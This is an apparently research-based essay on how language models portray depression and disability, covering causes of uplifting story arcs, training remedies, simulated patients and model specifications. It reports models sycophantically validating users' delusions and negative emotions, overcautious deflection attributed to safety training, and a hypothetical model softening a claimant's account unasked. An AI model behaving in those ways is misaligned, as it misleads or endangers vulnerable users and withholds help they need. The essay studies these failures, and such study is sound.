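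Lucy McGuirk and colleagues (2018) came closer with an experiment, reported in *Does a culture of happiness increase rumination over failure?* Participants tried to solve anagrams, some of which had no solution. Those who failed in a room decorated with motivational posters and books about happiness brooded over their failure more than those who failed in a plain room. Their situation resembles reading cheerful stories while one's own life is going badly, although failing at anagrams is much milder than six years of depression.

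There seems to be no randomised experiment that measures how model-written portrayals affect disabled or depressed readers. Disabled people have judged models' stories in focus groups and surveys, but their opinion of a story is not a measure of its effect on them. Goel, Mott and Ford (2026), in *The Labor of Storytelling*, interviewed 21 people with chronic illnesses and showed each four model-written community posts related to their own experience. One woman explained why she preferred hearing from people: "When it's coming from a person ... it hits you differently". The study had no comparison group and collected no ratings of the posts.

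Researchers could test this by recruiting people with depression who are not in immediate danger and randomly assigning them to one of four groups, each of which would read several posts a day for two weeks. The exposure must be repeated to test the critics' argument. One group would read model-written posts that end in acceptance, another would read model-written posts in which nothing resolves, a third would read a mixture of the two, and a control group would read posts about hobbies. The researchers could also tell half of each group that a model wrote the posts, to see whether knowing this matters.

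The researchers would measure hope, self-blame and suicidal thoughts before, during and after the two weeks. At the end, participants would write one account of their week for the other participants and another for the researchers alone. If people who had read about acceptance left more distress out of the shared account than people who had read the mixture, this would be direct evidence that uplifting stories lead people to hide their distress from others.

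The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. The trials of hopeful stories found a benefit of about 0.2 for vulnerable people, and detecting an effect of that size would take 392 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in total. The stories might reduce one reader's suicidal thoughts and increase another's self-blame, so the researchers would have to report both outcomes instead of combining them into a single wellbeing score. A separate study would have to repeat the test with disabled people who are not depressed.

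### What other people learn about illness

Uplifting portrayals might also reach people who decide who gets a job, treatment or benefits. The best relevant experiments used short stories written by people, and their results are mixed. In *Portraying mental illness and drug addiction as treatable health conditions*, Emma McGinty and colleagues (2015) had 3,940 Americans each read one of ten short descriptions. Descriptions of people with untreated schizophrenia, depression or heroin addiction made readers' attitudes more negative, while descriptions of successful treatment for schizophrenia or addiction made readers less willing to discriminate and less inclined to keep their distance.

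Defenders of hopeful portrayals can argue that making readers more willing to work beside people with mental illness helps those people even if they never read the stories. But readers may not become more willing to pay for their care. In *Communicating about Mental Illness and Violence* (2018), McGinty and colleagues assigned 1,326 Americans either to a control group or to read a story about serious mental illness that emphasised violence, barriers to treatment, or successful treatment and recovery. In the control group, 42% were willing to pay more tax to improve the mental health system, compared with 52% of those who read about barriers and 55% of those who read about violence, though the violence story also increased stigma. The researchers reported no such rise for the recovery story.

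This supports part of the critics' argument. Stories that mention the waiting list can win support for shortening it, which stories only about recovery may fail to do. However, failing to increase support is different from reducing it. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, not officials deciding a claim, and each read only one story. An experiment with benefits assessors or hiring managers could test whether reading many uplifting posts changes how they judge a person who is coping badly.

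### Software that brightens a person's own account

In the remaining case, the software changes something true that the person has to say. Suppose the invented writer who got up at two and takes tablets that do not work asks a model to improve her post for a benefits claim, and it writes that she faces daily challenges with determination and is exploring new treatments. Each phrase is defensible, but an assessor would no longer learn that she cannot get up in the morning or that the treatment has failed.

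Ziems and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, deliberately trained models to do something similar, rewriting complaints more positively without contradicting them. This may help someone who wants to see a problem differently, but it would be dangerous if a model did it unasked to a letter to a doctor. Rewriting might also change the writer's own views. In an experiment that Goel and colleagues cite, 1,506 people wrote with help from a model whose suggestions favoured one opinion, which changed both what they wrote and the views they reported afterwards. The experiment did not concern illness, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

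Goel and colleagues' interviews are the most direct evidence. Participants answered questions about an experience of illness, and the system then wrote three versions of the account based on Arthur Frank's restitution, chaos and quest narratives. A panel listed what each version had left out and why. Participants valued seeing the omissions, and many wanted to combine passages from different versions or keep their own wording. One said that AI writing could lose "the tone, or the nuance, or the humor" and "doesn't sound like me".

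Others felt heard when the system, before writing anything, showed them a list of statements it had extracted from the conversation. One woman said the statements made her feel "really understood and heard". Another felt empowered by them and thought she should at least try to speak up. Unlike an unrequested rewrite, these statements kept close to what the participants had said, and they could correct them.

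Leaving out details is sometimes appropriate. One man objected when a draft for his workplace mentioned his medication, because he did not want his employer to know about it. The same person may reasonably want a cheerful email to a manager and a blunt letter to a specialist, so a tool needs information about who will read the account before it omits anything.

People also describe how they are doing too positively, and software can help correct this. A woman with lupus and myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness, told Goel and colleagues that she records her bad days in ChatGPT. When a doctor asks how she has been, she first says she has been fine, then checks the record and finds that her blood pressure has been high for a week.

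## Why models write uplifting accounts, and what changes them

Bombieri and colleagues think that models' rosy accounts of disability "likely" come from preference training and safeguards. If raters and filters treat bitter or ambivalent posts as undesirable, a model learns to "err on the side of positivity". But they compared finished models with Reddit users, so they could not test this. Steenstra and colleagues also blame reinforcement learning from human feedback for the agreeableness that makes resistant patients hard to simulate, but they support this claim only with a citation. Developers need to know the cause, because retraining a model would be wasted effort if the prompt were causing the problem.

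### Four possible causes

If preference and safety training cause the uplifting accounts, a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, should write bleaker ones than the chatbot that developers make from it.

The uplifting arc may instead come from the base model's training data. The web is full of charity newsletters, recovery narratives and inspirational posts, and a model may have learned from them that people with depression write this way in public. If so, the base model should already produce the arc, and more often for disability than for most other subjects.

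Readers' taste could also play a part. *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S.* (Kate McLean and colleagues, 2020) found that Americans preferred stories in which something good came of a bad event, and thought better of the people who told them. If raters share this taste, they may choose the more redemptive of two posts even though nobody told them to avoid sadness. This would be part of the preference-training theory, because it would explain what that training rewards. If it is right, training with raters who care less for redemption should produce a gloomier model.

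Finally, the prompt may be too vague. "A person with depression" leaves the model to fill in a typical case, so adding details should change the story even without retraining.

These causes can work together. Preference training might, for instance, strengthen a pattern that the web supplied.

### What training does to a story

The most useful before-and-after comparison comes from fiction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the opening of a human story to four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, and had each version continue it. One was the base model. The others came from three successive stages of further training: *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program labelled the main emotion in each sentence. These are the approximate results for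 stories from *The New Yorker*:

| Emotion in the sentence | Human writers | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Further training removed most of the conflict, as the first theory predicts, but much of what replaced it was neutral narration. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning. A model could therefore make a depressed narrator as sad as a human writer would, but leave out conflict such as an argument with the benefits office.

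OLMo may be an extreme case. In three other model families, conflict, surprise and curiosity together fell from 55–68% of sentences to 33–39%. The human figure was 41%, so the writing from those models ended up only slightly calmer than human writing.

Supervised fine-tuning mattered as well as preference training. The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as human writers' style did. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 0.84 times the human level, and preference training cut it further to 0.49. Part of the first drop could come from the prompts, because the base model received only the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues say they can locate the changes but can't explain them.

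Other studies also suggest that further training doesn't always make a model's writing more cheerful. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that preference training muted the emotional tone of summaries by 30–40% with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 25–30% with a simpler method that learns directly from pairs of answers. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared how base and finished versions of three model families continued the same partial replies, and found that further training increased signs of distress in Google's Gemma. Neither study involved portrayals of disability, and a chatbot that sounds distressed in its own replies might still write a cheerful character.

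### Happy endings for everyone else

Models also write positively when nobody mentions disability. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, had four models write about 250 science-fiction stories each. They scored each pair of characters 1 if the two appeared together mostly in positive passages and −1 if the passages were mostly negative. The models' averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, while the average for human stories was −0.06. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, so some of the gap may reflect changes in science fiction since those stories were published. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found a similar bias when models answered as invented people. The models used words such as "harmony" and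 "support" more often than real respondents did, and used "failure" and "corruption" less often.

These happy endings do not all follow the same plot. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In the great majority, someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. Rettberg and Wigers say these stories put tradition above growth.

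GPT-4o mini also wrote some of the posts in Bombieri and colleagues' study, where mentioning a disability produced a story of personal growth. A general tendency toward pleasant endings cannot easily explain that change in plot. The model seems to have learned something about disability in particular, or about misfortune, but the comparison is only suggestive because a 1,500-word story and a social media post are different tasks.

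A pattern like this need not be common in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that base models learn from. They occur in preference data that current models probably share, but stories of this kind are rare even there. A small set of examples can apparently influence most of the stories a model writes. Recovery stories are far more common on the web than stories like these, so a similar search might instead trace recovery stories to the text that base models learn from.

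Researchers could test the causes directly with OLMo, whose developers publish its training data as well as its intermediate versions. Each version would continue the same opening, such as "I'm Sam, and I've had depression for six years. Today", because a base model continues text more reliably than it follows instructions. Readers who did not know which version wrote each post would count the uplifting arcs:

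- If the base model already wrote them about depression, the training text would be responsible.
- If they first became common after preference training, Bombieri and colleagues would be right.

A separate experiment could show raters pairs of posts that differ only in their last two sentences. This would measure their preference for redemptive endings without retraining a model.

### Adding detail to the prompt

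The easiest remedy is a more detailed prompt, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought simulated personality scores closer to those of real people. It attributes many known faults of simulated people, including bias, mainly to a lack of detail. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), however, reports that personas with real participants' demographics and personalities expressed much the same preferences about designs as personas with no features. The feedback often joined a generic compliment to an unrelated complaint, as in "Visibility is great, but makes me hesitant to recommend".

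Letting the model invent details can make its accounts more uplifting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, created about a million personas. The simplest had only an age, sex, race and state from census data, while the most elaborate had descriptions that a model wrote freely. As the model contributed more, the descriptions became more positive and the personas' votes moved further from real results, until the Democrats won every state in one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election. A user who asks for "realistic detail" about a depressed narrator may therefore get more of the model's defaults. Details from real people have worked better, at least for simulated patients, whose symptoms varied much more when researchers copied them from a health survey.

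Telling a model what to avoid does not seem to be enough. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human ones did, and neither listing things to avoid nor increasing the randomness of the output made much difference. An instruction not to be inspirational might remove the word "journey" but leave the uplifting plot.

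Changing how a model composes a story may work better. According to *Spoiler Alert* (2026), models given a single plain prompt tend to resolve a story's tension too early, and a structured writing process can reduce this. The study measured how easily a reader could predict the ending, and an unpredictable account of depression is not necessarily accurate. But the method at least targets the early recovery that Hoang and colleagues found in simulated patients.

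### Training a model on depressed people's conversations

Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eeyore* that prompts have limited effect because developers optimise general models to be positive, supportive and safe. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had already been through preference training, to play people with depression.

They first collected 3,042 human conversations from sources including Reddit threads about depression and recorded counselling sessions. Severe and moderate cases were too common, so they rebalanced the collection. Each conversation came with a profile of the person's circumstances, symptoms and habits of thought, and the model learned to produce that person's side of the conversation.

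Two rounds of preference training followed. For the first, the researchers changed 30% of the details in a profile, for example by turning a severe symptom into a mild one, and taught the model to favour replies based on the original profile. For the second, ten mental health professionals and senior psychology students chatted with the model and chose the reply that better matched a real depressed person with that profile. The second round used only 250 of their choices.

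Fifteen experienced counsellors or senior psychology students then compared Eeyore with Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, which both ran on the much larger GPT-4o. Eeyore averaged highest on all five qualities, including how closely its wording matched that of depressed people, though some differences were not statistically significant. The largest gains were in avoiding polished, over-detailed replies and in expressing emotion subtly.

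Eeyore is evidence against a simple version of Bombieri and colleagues' explanation. Preference training need not make a model more cheerful, since it was part of what made Eeyore sound more convincingly depressed. The effect depends on what raters are asked, because "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply sounds more like this depressed person?" can lead them to prefer opposite kinds of reply.

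Liu and colleagues did not test each stage separately, so the original conversations may account for most of the improvement. They also did not measure how quickly Eeyore's patients recover. About two-thirds of the people in the training conversations showed little resistance to support, so Eeyore may sound depressed and still agree too readily.

### A patient who takes time to trust

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) got large improvements without retraining a model. Its system gives GPT-4o a patient's history a little at a time. Each memory has a trust threshold on a scale from 1 to 4, and the patient's trust starts at 2.5. A good remark from the therapist usually adds 0.25 or 0.5, and a bad one subtracts as much. Reaching a memory of childhood rejection with a threshold of 3.5 would therefore take four slightly helpful exchanges, and one serious mistake would undo two of them.

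Before each reply, the system also chooses the patient's emotional reaction and then a behaviour. If the behaviour is resistance, the system picks a form that suits the patient, such as saying very little, changing the subject or becoming defensive.

Annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations about depression or anxiety without knowing which system had produced them. Each score is out of 5:

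| Version | Quality of resistance | Realistic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival system | 3.15 | 3.52 |
| PatientAct | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| No trust thresholds | 2.88 | 3.32 |
| No separate choice of reaction and behaviour | 2.98 | 3.55 |

The third row shows that a fuller prompt can make the portrayal worse. When the model had the patient's whole history from the start, it disclosed too much and resisted poorly. The first row combines the best scores from two rivals because no single rival led on both measures.

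The simulated therapist had instructions not to teach techniques or press for a solution, which probably made quick recoveries less likely in every system. Sabour and colleagues have not tested whether trainees learn more from these patients. They also had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations. It scored the version in the last row above the full system on all five measures, while the human annotators preferred the full system on every one. A developer who relied on the automated ratings would have chosen the less realistic patient.

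### Source material about Down syndrome

Another approach is to give the model something true to draw on. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines Persona-L, a tool that lets designers talk to simulated people with Down syndrome. The user chooses details such as age and occupation, then selects abilities, barriers and forms of support taken from accounts of real experience. When the user asks a question, the program retrieves relevant material from public sources and adds it to the prompt.

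People with Down syndrome face an unusually positive stereotype. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people described children with Down syndrome as affectionate and happy but hesitated to have them in ordinary classrooms. Wu's team therefore added a detector that highlights possible stereotypes in the simulated person's answers. For stereotypes about Down syndrome, it scored 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. But the test contained only 34 such sentences, and GPT-4 had generated most of the examples from 30 originals, so the detector may have scored well because the test sentences closely resembled those it was trained on.

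Ten caregivers and professionals assessed the tool, and their interviews suggested that stereotypes could also come from its tone and interface. Nobody with Down syndrome took part. Wu and colleagues argue that caregivers are reliable proxies when someone cannot give feedback directly, but many people with Down syndrome can say whether a character resembles them. The tool deliberately emphasises abilities, which corrects a bleak stereotype but could encourage an overly positive one.

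### Who judges, and who chooses

Bombieri and colleagues want disabled people to evaluate portrayals. This would fix an omission in their study, but it would not produce a single standard. Disabled readers of Smith and colleagues' stories often disagreed about which sentences were ableist, and Indian participants in another study welcomed praise that American participants disliked. If a developer averaged their ratings, the model might learn to write portrayals that match no actual reader's preferences.

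Letting people choose how they are portrayed avoids some of this difficulty. Bombieri and colleagues point out that one person may enjoy being portrayed as an example of resilience while another finds it disrespectful to their pain. They doubt that corrections for whole groups can solve this and favour tailoring portrayals to the person, though they have not tested this approach. A tool that helps someone write about her illness could let her choose whether the account ends on a hopeful note.

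Letting users choose the tone works best when they are the subject. If a user asks for a post by an invented stranger, the people who will read it have had no say in its tone. A user in crisis might also choose the bleakest tone available.

### When a chatbot agrees with despair

The strongest objection to removing the positivity is that a chatbot may mirror a user's despair and deepen it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the updated model's responses pleased users by validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

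Training on what people like can push a model towards gloom or cheer, depending on the mood of the person it is answering. A prompt that gives only a persona expresses no mood, which may be why this training doesn't make model-written posts sad.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) based 30 simulated users on 40 real cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Another model played these users in 16-turn conversations that moved from small talk to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one with only the distress.

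When users had delusions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 validated them in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. Models recognised distress about equally well whether or not the user had delusions, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct a user with delusions to help. In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 8B suggests help for self-harm in one conversation and treats self-harm as meaningful in the other.

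These failures increased as a model accepted more of the user's premises, but did not vary with how much it validated the user's emotions. This suggests that a chatbot can be sympathetic without being dangerous, although the measurements of emotional validation were less reliable. Human annotators agreed much less about validation (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a reply confirmed a delusion (0.77).

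Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. Telling models to check for delusions and how to respond reduced their agreement with delusions, but they still referred users to help less often than in conversations without delusions.

Hopelessness is not usually a delusion, and the study did not test whether models agree that a user will never recover. But someone who says "people like me don't get better" also states a premise that a chatbot can accept or question. Aquilina and colleagues describe how clinicians respond to delusions with *non-collusive empathy*, acknowledging what a person is going through without endorsing the false belief. The same approach suits hopelessness, although a depressed person's prediction might turn out to be right.

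A chatbot can also be too cautious. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models on prolonged exposure, a therapy in which people revisit traumatic memories, and on questioning negative thoughts in cognitive behavioural therapy. Both require the therapist to engage with painful material. The researchers found the same kinds of failure in both, which they attribute to safety training that leads models to deflect. All the judges were other models, so clinicians still need to check the result.

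### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to help users feel heard without trying to replace professional help. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge users' feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas.

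Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude can give emotional support while helping the person find other support in their life. Claude may choose what to emphasise and phrase things compassionately, but it must not mislead people, even with white lies. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk.

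Both companies' rules allow for sadness. They also say a model should not promise a recovery it cannot foresee or agree that recovery is impossible. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with delusions at low rates, which is consistent with these aims, but Aquilina and colleagues did not investigate which part of the training produced this result.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose the writer of the second invented post sends this to a chatbot:

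> It's been six years. The new tablets don't work any more than the old ones did. I owe my sister money and I can't pick up when she rings. People like me don't get better.

The message contains some facts, a good deal of exhaustion and, in its last sentence, a prediction. Here are three possible replies:

- **Cheerful:** "Six years shows how strong you are! Every setback brings you closer to the right treatment, and brighter days are coming."
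- **Despairing:** "That makes sense. After six years it probably won't change, and your sister may be losing patience too."
- **Acknowledging:** "Six years, and another tablet that hasn't helped. No wonder you're worn out. I can't promise when this will ease, but these tablets failing doesn't mean nothing will work, and your doctor needs to know. When you say people like you don't get better, are you having thoughts of suicide?"

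The cheerful reply rejects her prediction, but it has no grounds for its own promise and ignores everything else she said. It is a clear case of incongruent positivity. The despairing reply sounds more attentive because it takes her seriously, but it treats her prediction as fact and adds a guess about her sister that could make her feel worse.

In the acknowledging reply, the chatbot accepts the facts and the exhaustion and disputes only the prediction, without claiming that she will recover. It also asks directly about suicide, and research has not found that asking gives people the idea. If she says yes, the next reply should help her reach a crisis line or someone who can be with her, and leave the debt for later. If she says no, the chatbot could offer to help her write two lines to her sister.

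The same distinction applies to portrayals. In her original post, she describes the pharmacy, the debt and the useless tablets, but never says that nobody recovers. A model could write many posts like it without endorsing hopelessness.

A narrator who says they will never get better is harder to handle. Many people with depression believe this, so a model that never let a narrator say it would leave out part of the illness. The narrator can state the belief while the rest of the post gives readers a reason to doubt it, perhaps by mentioning that the narrator's sister keeps ringing.
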